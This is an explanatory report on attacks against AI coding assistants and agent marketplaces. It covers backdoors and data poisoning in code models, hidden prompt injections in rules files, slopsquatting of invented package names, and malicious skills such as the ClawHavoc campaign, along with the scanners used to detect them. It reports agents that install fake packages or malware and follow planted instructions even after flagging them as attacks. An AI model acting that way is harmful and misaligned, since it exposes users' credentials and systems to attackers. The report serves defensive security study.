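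The attack is harder to notice if the model writes insecure code only after a trigger, such as a particular comment. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, a 2026 paper on finding such models, describes planted examples that come in pairs, where one uses the secure function and the other contains the trigger and the insecure function. From these pairs, the model learns to write secure code unless the trigger is present. A few examples can be enough if the trigger is rare elsewhere in the training data, because almost nothing else then teaches the model what should follow it.

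People who prepare training data can scan it for insecure code. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) looked for ways around such scans. They first hid the insecure code in docstrings, the explanatory text inside Python programs, which scanners usually ignore. In a second attack, which gave the paper its name, they also left out the code's most suspicious word. They made several copies of each example, and in each copy they put a different random word in the gap and repeated it in the trigger text. The model learned to copy the word from the trigger into the gap. When a developer's code contained the missing word in the right place, the model completed the insecure code, even though the planted files had never contained it in full.

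Aghakhani and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of the data used to fine-tune a small model, then asked it for ten suggestions per test prompt. The model gave at least one insecure suggestion for about 20% of the prompts, compared with 42% when they planted the insecure code openly. Both figures count all ten suggestions, so a developer who looks only at the first would see insecure code less often.

*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of examples an attacker needs by selecting those in which the trigger most affects a model's output. The method beat earlier ones by the widest margin when the smallest share of the data was poisoned, and the selected examples also worked against other models.

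### How many documents an attacker needs

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the best-known result on how much poisoned data a backdoor requires (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

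This backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, rather than insecure code. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training, in which a developer turns a raw model into a useful assistant. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* notes that earlier studies suggest more complex attacks are much harder.

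A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported a backdoor that did survive. The researchers, some of them in an Anthropic fellowship programme, trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on web text, 0.1% of which they had poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to act as a command-line agent. The most effective poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose, for example in the notes to a software change, that a certain situation called for a certain command. The command downloaded a program from the attacker's address and ran it.

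One trigger was a folder path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an employee's request without any action by the attacker. With this trigger, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. It did so for only 10.5% when the trigger was an odd string of punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to plant. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tests of ability.

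The experiment used far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues equate 2,500 documents with 0.0005% of their training text, so 0.1% is about 500,000. When they used only 2,500, the agent issued the command for 1.4% of requests, in a single training run with the weaker trigger. They did not test small amounts of poison with the folder path. They also planted only one fixed command and leave open whether an attacker could plant something subtler, such as security flaws adapted to each program the agent edits.

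An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for text posted in public comment sections, using simulated comments on pages from a large web archive:

- 3.4% of the pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the comments survived when software extracted the text from the page.
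- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters that developers use to select training data.

Multiplying these gives a chance of about 0.13% per page. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the data would have to try about 190,000 pages. Only about 6,500 of those would have a comment section, so an attacker who could find them in advance would have much less work, provided that the sites accepted the comments.

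It is unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. Hu and colleagues found that the attack worked better on larger models. But when Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another, larger models kept less of it after post-training. The two teams planted different kinds of behaviour, and both used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

An attacker can publish a poisoned model instead of trying to get into someone else's training data. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, fine-tuned open-weight models to write vulnerable code when the developer's existing code followed a particular formatting style. Many projects enforce such a style automatically, so the trigger would appear in every request from their developers. One model wrote code that failed to check its input properly in 95% of cases with the trigger style, while its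 scores on standard programming tests fell by less than 5%. The attacker must still persuade developers to choose the poisoned model.

All of these results come from laboratories, and Sophos had no evidence of poisoned models outside research. Attackers have instead used text that the assistant reads while it works, which takes effect immediately, so they don't have to wait for someone to train a model.

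### Hidden instructions in rules files

A rules file contains standing instructions for a coding assistant, such as which libraries to use and how to format code. According to *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026), Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, GitHub Copilot uses copilot-instructions.md, and several assistants can read AGENTS.md. The assistant Cursor has its own folder for rules. Good rules take effort to write, so developers often download files that others have shared.

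An attacker can add an instruction to a file that the assistant reads, and the assistant may treat it as one of the project's requirements. This is a prompt injection. As *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) points out, the file does not need to contain any malware, because the assistant has the access it needs to carry out the instruction. A scanner that looks for malicious code would therefore find nothing.

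A developer who reads the file may not find anything either. In March 2025, *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) described how an attacker could hide instructions using special Unicode characters that a model reads but a person does not see on the screen. Karliner's company, Pillar Security, tested this with an instruction to add an outside script to web pages. SC Media reports that the hidden text presented the script as a security measure required by company policy and told the assistant not to mention it. When asked for a web page, both Copilot and Cursor added the script without mentioning it in their replies.

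The instruction can also make the assistant act directly on the developer's machine. In a test described in *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), Copilot ran a command from a malicious rules file without asking the user to confirm. Criminals such as TeamPCP have also used this method, with files that DUSTMAKER planted.

*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a rules file could make an assistant use an attacker's package. The planted text told the assistant to replace a popular package with a fake one, such as "numpy_hl" for NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. The rules file supplied the fake names, so the models did not invent them, despite the word "hallucination" in the title. The fakes worked like the originals but also printed a harmless message. The researchers kept them on a private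 copy of the package registry and let the agents work without human approval.

Wang and colleagues improved the planted text automatically by testing it on their own agent, then tried it on other products. Depending on the package, Cursor imported the fake in 69% to 98% of tasks and Claude Code in 31% to 59%. These tasks asked for a new program in a single file. When they tested agents on 43 tasks that required changes to existing projects, the success rate fell to 18.6%. They think the planted text had less influence because the model had much more code to read. Professional developers mostly work on existing projects, so the lower figure may be closer to what an attacker could expect in a company.

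The researchers also examined what Claude Code did in all 87 tasks that called for NumPy:

- In 27, it used the fake package. In three of these, it had identified the instruction as an attack and followed it anyway.
- In 33, it tried to import the fake, received an error because the package was not installed, and went back to NumPy.
- In 16, it refused because the instruction looked suspicious.
- In 11, it used NumPy and did not mention the instruction.

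The largest group was therefore safe only because the fake was not yet on the machine. If an earlier task had installed it, the import would have succeeded.

Prompt injection detectors did not reliably tell poisoned rules files from clean ones. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on 100 clean files and 100 poisoned copies. The detector that best balanced misses against false alarms missed 21% of the poisoned files and flagged 11% of the clean ones. Poisoned rules files are hard to detect because legitimate ones also consist of instructions to a model.

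### PromptMink

Attackers can also influence an assistant through package documentation. A coding agent that needs a certain function may search a registry, read several package descriptions and choose the package that seems to fit. In April 2026, ReversingLabs described PromptMink, a campaign that appears to have exploited this selection process.

*Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) traces one case of poisoned code to a change that developers made on 28 February to openpaw-graveyard, a program that traded cryptocurrency automatically. The project's records list Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author of the change, which added a package named @solana-launchpad/sdk. This package offered cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code itself, but one of its dependencies, @validate-sdk/v2, did. Presented as a tool for checking data, the dependency searched the computer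 for passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers, who could use them to get into the user's cryptocurrency wallets.

The attackers kept the bait and the malware in separate packages, so the bait could stay on npm and build up a reputation even when the malware was removed. When npm removed an earlier malicious package on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name the same day and made the bait package depend on it. ReversingLabs counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months. Later versions of the malware also copied entire projects and gave the attackers a way to log in to the machine. The attackers also moved the malicious code into compiled files, which a language model cannot easily read.

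ReversingLabs infers that the documentation was aimed at AI agents, because the attackers published so many packages and described each one as highly effective at its task. Pezo found a second case on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, where a bot wrote that it needed a function in the bait package to create a cryptocurrency. Attackers who target agents also have an advantage over those who target people, because they can give the same model a typical task and revise the documentation until the model picks the package.

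The evidence for this aim is suggestive but limited. People also read package documentation, and boastful descriptions are common. A record that lists a model as co-author does not show whether the model or the developer chose the package. Pezo writes that the packages deceived coding agents more successfully than people, but gives no count of human victims. The company sells package scanning and recommends its own tools for coding agents as a remedy. It attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, partly because of the hosting service and the focus on cryptocurrency.

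Even if the attackers wrote the documentation for people, the case shows how an agent can help malware enter a project. A reviewer who checked only the package named in the change would have found working code. Finding the malware would have required checking the package's dependencies too.

### Registering packages that a model invents

A hallucinated package is a software package that a model names but that does not exist. It usually does little harm, because the installation fails and the developer or agent looks for an alternative. In an attack known as "slopsquatting", however, an attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name. The next time a model suggests that package, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs.

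The attacker only needs to ask popular models many programming questions, check which of the suggested packages do not exist, and register some of those names. This requires no special access to the model and no access to the victim. PyPI and npm let anyone register a package for free and do not review a new publisher's first package. Churilov spent about $1,160 on model access to collect such names for research (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026).

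Churilov repeated a study by Spracklen and colleagues, who had tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 on 576,000 code samples. In the original study, the models invented 205,474 different package names. On average, 21.7% of the packages suggested by open models did not exist, compared with 5.2% for commercial models. The widely repeated figure of about a fifth fits the open models but greatly overstates the rate for commercial ones.

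In April 2026, Churilov gave the same programming questions to five newer models and collected almost 200,000 answers. In November, he checked the package names in those answers against the live registries and counted only those that had not existed when a model suggested them.

| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented | Share of answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
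| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the test, did about as well as the others, so the large gap of 2024 had disappeared among these models. GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. The test did not cover agents that can look up a package before suggesting it. Those agents should make fewer such mistakes.

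These figures depend on how a researcher counts. Churilov reported rates about a quarter higher in earlier versions of the paper. One reason was that some Python packages are installed under one name and used in code under another, so he had counted correct code as a mistake.

### Why a name has to recur

Registering a package name that a model invented helps an attacker only if a model suggests the name again, because otherwise nobody will request the package. If the name recurs when different people ask similar questions, the package can bring in victims for as long as it stays online.

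Churilov's data suggest that a small group of names would be far more useful to an attacker than the rest. Of the 2,282 names that the models invented, 104 came from all five models. These shared names were less than 5% of the total but accounted for 42% of the mentions. They appeared 26 times each on average, compared with fewer than twice for the others. Churilov asked each model each question only once, so these counts measure how often names recur across questions and models, not how reliably a model repeats a name when asked the same question again.

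A shared name can also reach customers of several AI companies. Churilov suggests that models learn the same mistakes from the same tutorials, or apply a naming pattern too widely. One company cannot fix this for everyone by improving its own model.

An invented package name can also spread without the model repeating it. If someone saves a model's answer containing the name in a tutorial or an agent skill, every agent that follows the instructions will try to install the same missing package. Whoever then registers the name can supply the package to all of them, including agents whose own models would never have invented the name.

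Some of the shared names are unavailable to attackers. Four of the 104 were in sections of npm that belong to an organisation, where outsiders cannot publish. PyPI also blocks some names, including those it considers too similar to existing ones.

### How often attackers register invented names

Churilov accidentally published an earlier list of shared names on 30 April 2026 and did not fully remove it until November. He used the mistake to test whether publication attracts attackers. Over about six months, somebody registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% of each group. The test was too small to rule out a moderate effect from publication.

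One of the 25 new packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Another was an empty package whose publisher said it was there to reserve the name. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, so they may include harmless packages, attacks and attempts by defenders to block a name. The malicious package proves that an attacker published malware under a name that models invent, but not that the attacker got the name from a model or that anyone installed the package on a model's advice.

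The models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages before the registries removed them. Churilov calls such names natural targets for attackers, but an attacker cannot simply re-register the 13 on npm, because npm has put its own placeholder packages under those names.

A package that exists is not necessarily safe. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the packages that small local models hallucinated were already on PyPI, as low-quality packages that occupy a name or resemble a better-known one. Churilov would have excluded these because the names already existed, so this result does not contradict his registration rate of 1%. An agent that only looks up the name would accept such a package, so it would also need to check who published it, how long it has existed and whether it does what the task requires.

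### Telling poisoned code from a mistake

Coding assistants also write insecure code when nobody has attacked them. Aghakhani and colleagues cite studies in which Copilot made potentially dangerous suggestions, and one in which people with access to a coding model produced more security flaws than people without it. The insecure Flask function from their experiment could come from a poisoned model, but a model that had learned a bad habit from ordinary public code could write the same line.

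A security team can look for the source of a flaw by repeating the request under different conditions. If the flaw disappears when the team removes the rules file, that file is the likely source, and the team should check it for hidden characters. To test whether the model is poisoned, the team can give the same task to another model, or reformat the existing code in case its style is the trigger. The team should run each test several times because a model's answers vary. Hu and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that unpoisoned models never issued the attacker's command, even with the trigger present, so chance could not explain the result.

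Such tests work less well when the team does not know what the trigger might be. A flaw that appears in many unrelated tasks is more likely to be a bad habit, but a rare one could be a bad habit or the result of poisoning. The team has to repair the code. If a poisoned file, package or model caused the flaw, the team also has to remove that source, or the assistant may write the same flaw again.

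## How are agent marketplaces poisoned?

An agent marketplace supplies both instructions and code, so an attacker who publishes a skill there can combine the methods of a poisoned rules file and a poisoned package. Most documented attacks took place on ClawHub, the official marketplace for the agent OpenClaw. A later one took place on skills.sh, a catalogue owned by the cloud company Vercel.

### What a user accepts by installing a skill

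To install a skill, the user or the agent copies its folder into the agent's add-ons directory. The agent then relies on the skill's description to decide when to use it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that the skill's author writes this description and that nothing checks whether the rest of the file matches it.

The user normally approves a skill only once. Somebody who installs an image converter expects it to read and write images, but unless the product has other checks, the skill can direct the agent to do anything the agent can do, in every later session. Li, Wu and colleagues call this mismatch the "consent gap". In December 2025, the research team Cato CTRL demonstrated it with a skill for making GIFs. The skill's script also downloaded and ran ransomware, while the agent received only the script's harmless output.

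A user's approval also covers later versions of a skill, because it applies to the skill and not to the exact text the user saw. An author can declare which tools a skill needs, but the standard does not require agents to restrict the skill to those tools. Claude Code takes the declaration into account, while Anthropic's toolkit for building agents ignores it.

The damage a malicious skill can do depends on where it runs. Anthropic's online service runs skills in a sandbox. OpenClaw runs on the user's machine, where a malicious skill can reach essentially the whole system unless the user has set up a sandbox, as VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) explains.

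### Why the text deceives both the agent and the person

Many legitimate skills need another program to work, so a setup section near the top of the file looks normal. An attacker can use that section to give instructions for installing malware.

Trend Micro found 39 skills that required a program called "OpenClawCLI", which was a cover for an infostealer. In an informal comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the trick and stopped when OpenClaw ran on it. When OpenClaw ran on the older GPT-4o, the agent either installed the program silently or kept asking the user to install it. A user may take such a request for advice from a trusted assistant. The malware also displayed a fake password prompt, so the attackers still needed to deceive the user.

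Other victims read the setup instructions themselves. *ClawHavoc*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, describes documentation of 500 to 700 lines, probably written with AI, that covered a skill's functions in convincing detail. The attackers placed the harmful step under a heading such as "Prerequisites". Antiy compares this to ClickFix, a common fraud in which a fake error message persuades people to paste a command into their computer. The company argues that technically skilled people can be easier to deceive this way, because they know how to open a command line and are used to installing extra programs for AI tools.

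The method also gets past ordinary antivirus software. VirusTotal examined a skill called "Yahoo Finance" that no antivirus program had flagged. The file contained almost no code, and the malware stayed on another website until somebody followed the skill's instructions.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released a weekend project called Clawdbot in November 2025. It became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw two days later. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60,000 people starred it on GitHub within four days of the second name change. The new users needed OpenClaw skills, and many could not have known which names were official.

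The Hacker News (2026) reports that anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. Antiy dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 more malicious skills.

The security company Koi checked every skill on the marketplace and announced on 1 February that 341 were malicious. Koi (2026) gave the name ClawHavoc to a group of 335 that worked in nearly the same way. Each looked like a useful tool but required the user to install a helper program first.

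On Windows, the user downloaded a ZIP file from GitHub and opened it with a password from the instructions. The password kept automatic scanners from inspecting the ZIP file's contents. The program inside recorded what the user typed, including passwords and API keys.

On a Mac, the user copied a command from a text-sharing website and ran it. The command looked like part of an official installer, but it fetched Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer collects passwords from browsers and from Apple's password store, along with SSH keys, Telegram chats and cryptocurrency wallets.

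The choice of Macs made sense because people were reportedly buying Mac Minis to run OpenClaw around the clock, according to The Hacker News. About half of the ClawHavoc skills that Koi categorized involved cryptocurrency or the betting site Polymarket. Hackread's *17% of 3rd-Party Add-Ons for OpenClaw Used in Crypto Theft* gives a similar share, about 54%, from research by the security company Bitdefender. Other skills posed as YouTube tools, Google Workspace connections or automatic updaters. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it.

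Stealing access to AI models does not seem to have been the main aim. The version of Atomic Stealer that Trend Micro analysed skipped the settings files where developers often keep API keys for language models, and Trend Micro could not explain why. But one of the six malicious skills outside the ClawHavoc group targeted those keys. It posed as a weather tool and sent OpenClaw's own settings file to the attacker.

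Two others contained working code for searching Polymarket. One line among hundreds of ordinary ones gave the attacker command-line access to the computer. It ran only when the user asked for a search, so a reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it.

### How ClawHub responded

By 3 February, the project had manually removed the malicious skills it knew about. Steinberger also added a button for reporting a skill, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill with more than three reports from different users. This system depends on somebody recognising the attack, and a few accounts working together could also use it to hide a legitimate skill.

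The clean-up was incomplete. Antiy found 60 malicious skills from one account still available, with a total of 14,285 downloads. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that the marketplace removed a fake version of the ClawHub tool on 3 February, but that a copy named "clawdhub1" was still available and had nearly 100 installations. Trend Micro found that the code of removed skills remained in ClawHub's GitHub repository, and that other skill catalogues carried the same malicious skills.

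### Why the counts differ

Several other teams have counted malicious skills for OpenClaw. Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* reports the company's first scans of ClawHub. An academic audit, *ClawdPwned*, assessed skills against a standard list of security risks for language models. The latest figure comes from the security company Acronis, as reported by Pogorelec (2026) in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*.

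| Who counted | When (2026) | Malicious skills | Skills examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 (12%) | 2,857, all those on ClawHub at the time |
| Antiy | 5 February | 1,184 | ClawHub's upload history, including removed skills |
| Bitdefender | Early February | Almost 900 (nearly 20%) | Skills on ClawHub |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 (8%) | Over 10,700 |
| *ClawdPwned* | No date given | 49 "likely malicious" (2%) | 2,556 |
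| Acronis, in Pogorelec | November | Over 575 | No total given |

Antiy's total is higher than Koi's first figure, although Antiy published it only four days later. Much of the difference is because Koi counted what was in the marketplace on one day, while Antiy counted everything it could find in the upload history.

The number of malicious skills Koi counted more than doubled in two weeks, but their share fell from 12% to 8% because the marketplace almost quadrupled in size. Koi describes the 824 malicious skills as its findings so far, so they may include some that ClawHub had already removed. In that case, less than 8% of the skills still on offer were malicious.

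Counts of malicious skills also depend on the standard for calling a skill malicious. *ClawdPwned* examined nearly as many skills as Koi's first audit but found only a seventh as many that were likely malicious. The two teams may have examined the marketplace at different times or required different evidence. Some widely quoted figures measure vulnerabilities, which can be honest mistakes, rather than malice. For example, Li, Wu and colleagues cite a scan of 42,447 skills in which 26.1% had at least one vulnerability.

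Acronis's lower figure has no total or period, so it cannot be compared with the earlier counts and does not show that the problem had shrunk by November. Acronis also reports that some of the skills installed cryptocurrency miners, so attackers used OpenClaw skills for compute hijacking too.

The sources also disagree about how many malicious skills to attribute to the most active account, hightower6eu. VirusTotal counted 314 on 2 February, and Bitdefender counted 354. Antiy counted 677 by 5 February but recorded 354 uploads on 31 January alone, so the smaller figures are probably earlier or partial counts of the same activity.

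According to Antiy, hightower6eu and one other account uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 packages (90%). Bitdefender saw the second account submit a new skill every few minutes. A limit on uploads per account would have slowed both, though the attackers could have spread the work over more accounts. Bitdefender also suspects that some attackers had taken over real developers' accounts. One account from 2016 had published both clean and malicious skills. A minimum account age doesn't stop attackers who take over old accounts.

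### What got through after ClawHub added scanning

After these reports, ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal and a scanner called ClawScan, and blocking downloads of any skill they flagged as malicious. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that the marketplace grew from fewer than 2,000 skills in January to nearly 50,000 in April.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for the financial charting service TradingView. Like ClawHavoc, they used a fake prerequisite and a text-sharing website, but with a new server and a different infostealer. ClawHub's automatic check passed one and gave no verdict on the other, although more than 300 skills had used almost the same wording in January and February.

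A third skill, omnicogg, delivered Atomic Stealer from the same server as the original campaign. The attacker put the harmful command at the start of the README and followed it with 22 megabytes of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip files above a certain size, so they never reached the command. JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception* reports that people had downloaded this skill over 5,000 times in less than three weeks. JFrog disclosed it in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

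The last two skills worked without installing malware. One of them, money-radar, offered comparisons of banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. The skill's instructions required the agent to download a list of about 60 products from a website the publisher controlled before answering any question. The agent always had to use the links in that list, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the agent's advice at any time by editing the list. Websites have long earned money from such links, but here the agent included them in a personal recommendation to the user.

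The other, letssendit, used agents to manipulate the price of a new cryptocurrency token. Unit 42 describes the scheme as follows:

1. Agents with the skill send cryptocurrency to the operator's wallet.
2. When enough agents have joined, the operator buys tokens at the lowest price before giving any to the agents.
3. The token goes on public sale, and outside buyers may mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand.
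4. The operator sells at the higher price, and the later buyers lose money.

A scanner that looks for stolen passwords or unknown programs would find neither in these two skills. To recognise the fraud, a reviewer has to work out who profits when the agent follows the instructions.

After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts behind them. It also began working with the chip maker NVIDIA on further checks, which ClawHub announced on 1 June. Unit 42 does not estimate how many other malicious skills the scanners missed, or report how much money the two financial schemes made.

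### Skills that turned malicious later

In a campaign on skills.sh, the attacker published harmless skills first. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign to 2 July 2026, when someone copied the whole code repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to a GitHub organisation with a similar name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July and were identical to the real ones, so a check then would have found nothing wrong.

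On 11 July, the attacker added harmful setup instructions in seven places in the repository, telling the agent to download and run a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords and keys. The program's targets included cloud credentials, package registry tokens and the settings of coding assistants. The skills kept their names and install counts, and ranked eighth that day on the marketplace's list of trending skills.

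The attacker kept the harmful command out of the main skill files, so a reviewer who read only the main file saw a description of a legitimate task. A skill for planning work, for example, referred the agent to another skill, which referred it to the setup guide if Paperclip was not running. In the guide, the attacker called their copy the only supported version and told agents to avoid the real package.

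Zenity discovered the campaign late on 1 August. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. The attacker had poisoned the setup guide 22 days before the removal.

According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, Zenity also found dozens of other suspicious skills, almost a third of which used Claude Code and OpenClaw to install malware. The researchers found hundreds of empty packages too, whose names someone had reserved, apparently for later attacks.

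### Why a download count is not a victim count

By the time Vercel removed the Paperclip copies, their counters showed more than 1.7 million installs in total. TechRadar's headline put "1.7 million downloads" next to the claim about victims. But Zenity Labs warns that the figure combines installs of all the skills in the family, and says it does not know how many different people were affected.

The true number could be far smaller. Several of the skills had counters close to 300,000, which suggests that people often installed the whole family together and that the marketplace counted each skill separately. The counters also include repeat installs and installs from before 11 July, when the skills were still clean. Even after that date, an agent ran the malicious program only if it followed the setup guide or used the attacker's copy of Paperclip. But the counters would exclude anyone who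 copied the files from elsewhere.

Attackers can also inflate download counts themselves. In early 2026, security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a harmless test skill with a simulated backdoor on OpenClaw's marketplace. He told The Stack that he was able to push its download count above 4,000 because the marketplace did not check for repeat downloads by the same person. The skill reached first place. O'Reilly reported that 16 developers in seven countries ran its code within eight hours, and a real attacker could have entered their computers.

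The security company Silverfort later found an even simpler way to do this. VPN Central's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts* explains that ClawHub had left the function that increases a skill's download count open to the public. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how its researchers could have used this flaw to make any skill number one.

Attackers also use fake downloads and reviews to promote malicious skills. Li, Wu and colleagues cite the security company Mitiga, which observed automated accounts downloading malicious skills in bulk and leaving positive reviews. They also cite a report that one malicious skill reached the top of its category during ClawHavoc. A high rank brings in real users, whose downloads help keep the skill there. Agents that install skills automatically may also prefer popular ones, and an attacker can further raise the chance of installation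 by writing a description that seems to match as many requests as possible.

Li, Wu and colleagues list the Paperclip campaign as another case of manipulated rankings. Zenity's account shows that the skills were trending but includes no evidence that the attacker faked the installs. Some people may have chosen the copies simply because their names looked right.

### What is new compared with npm and PyPI

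Most of these methods come from attacks on package registries. The event-stream attacker also gained trust with harmless changes before adding malicious code in 2018. Attackers have used misspelled names and stolen accounts on npm and PyPI for years. Koi had seen the same pattern in browser extensions.

A malicious package can take everything the developer's account can read, as the LiteLLM releases did, so skills widen an attacker's access less than some descriptions suggest. Li, Wu and colleagues, for example, contrast a package, which acts inside one application, with a skill, which acts in the user's whole environment. A skill is more dangerous mainly because it can also use the agent's connections. If the user has linked an agent to email and a calendar, a malicious skill can act through those accounts without stealing a password.

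The larger difference is that a skill, like a poisoned rules file, can do harm without containing any malicious code. The money-radar skill needed only an instruction about which links to use, and an honest shop might give its own assistant a similar instruction.

Registries also have more experience finding malware. The attacker behind the Paperclip copies published two infostealers on PyPI in July, and researchers found one within two hours and the other within one. The skills that the same attacker published went unnoticed for three weeks. The comparison is limited because it involves one attacker and people kept downloading the PyPI packages until 26 July. Still, outside researchers were already checking new PyPI packages, and PyPI had a public system for reporting malicious ones.

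Malicious skills are also harder to remove than malicious packages. Once a registry removes a bad version of a package, build systems that download their packages afresh stop receiving it. But people copy skills into projects and other catalogues, and the standard has no way to withdraw those copies. After the Paperclip takedown, users still had to find and delete the skills themselves.

ChatGPT plugins, an earlier type of add-on, avoided several of these problems. OpenAI reviewed them before publication, and each plugin ran on its provider's servers and could perform only the operations it had listed. But writing one required programming, few developers or users adopted them, and OpenAI closed the system in April 2024. Anyone who can write instructions in plain language can make a skill, which helped the format spread but also made it easy for attackers to produce hundreds of them.

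## Can scanning and review keep malicious skills out?

ClawHub began scanning skills after the ClawHavoc campaign, but Unit 42 later found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Scanners can remove much of the mass-produced malware from a marketplace. They are less reliable against skills that do harm through ordinary-looking instructions, and they cannot detect malicious content that an author adds after the scan.

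### What each kind of check can see

The simplest check compares a skill's files with known malware. The scanner calculates a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file does, and looks it up in a database. Antivirus programs also search for characteristic fragments of known malware. These methods are fast, rarely flag harmless files and work well against attackers who upload the same thing many times. In *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered 597 malicious skills from ClawHub's history, but only 100 remained after they removed identical copies.

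However, an attacker can avoid an exact match by changing one word. The database may also have little information about a skill's text. VirusTotal (2026) describes an agent plugin that automatically submits compiled programs for analysis but never scripts or text files. Even in strict mode, the plugin blocks only files whose exact hash VirusTotal has already flagged.

Static analysis examines a skill's code without running it, using rules that describe suspicious operations, such as reading a password file or contacting an unknown address. This takes little computation, and a person can see which rule triggered a warning. Wang and colleagues point out that such rules miss malicious code rewritten in an unfamiliar way and harmful instructions in plain language. They give the example of a server troubleshooting skill whose instructions tell the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files.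 A settings file adds the user's Amazon credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it. A scanner that checks each file separately may miss the theft because each step looks plausible on its own.

A language model can read a skill's instructions and code together and judge whether they fit its stated purpose. Google describes a settings file that would cause code to be downloaded from the internet and run when a developer opened the project folder. VirusTotal's language-model tool, Code Insight, flagged the file for this behavior, and a Mandiant analyst confirmed that it was malicious. But the text under review can contain a prompt injection aimed at the reviewing model, or a reassuring description that misleads it.

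The remaining method is to run the skill in a sandbox and record which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. Disguised code still has to act, so this can expose an attack that looks harmless on the page. A test reveals only what happens during the test, though, and some malware stays inactive when it detects a test environment. (A sandbox can also contain a skill after installation, which is a separate defence.)

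Harm that consists only of words is hard to record by monitoring a sandbox. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent run thousands of malicious skills in a sandbox. The code-based attacks left a median of seven matching traces, such as a file access or a network connection. Attacks through instructions alone left none that the monitoring software could use, so the researchers had a language model judge the agent's replies.

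### How scanners performed in tests

Guo and colleagues then tested 12 scanner set-ups on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They had collected 703 of the malicious skills from real attacks, generated 3,214 by placing known attack patterns in ordinary skills, and taken the other 27 from the scanners' own test files. The table gives six of the results.

| Scanner | Main method | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
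|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |

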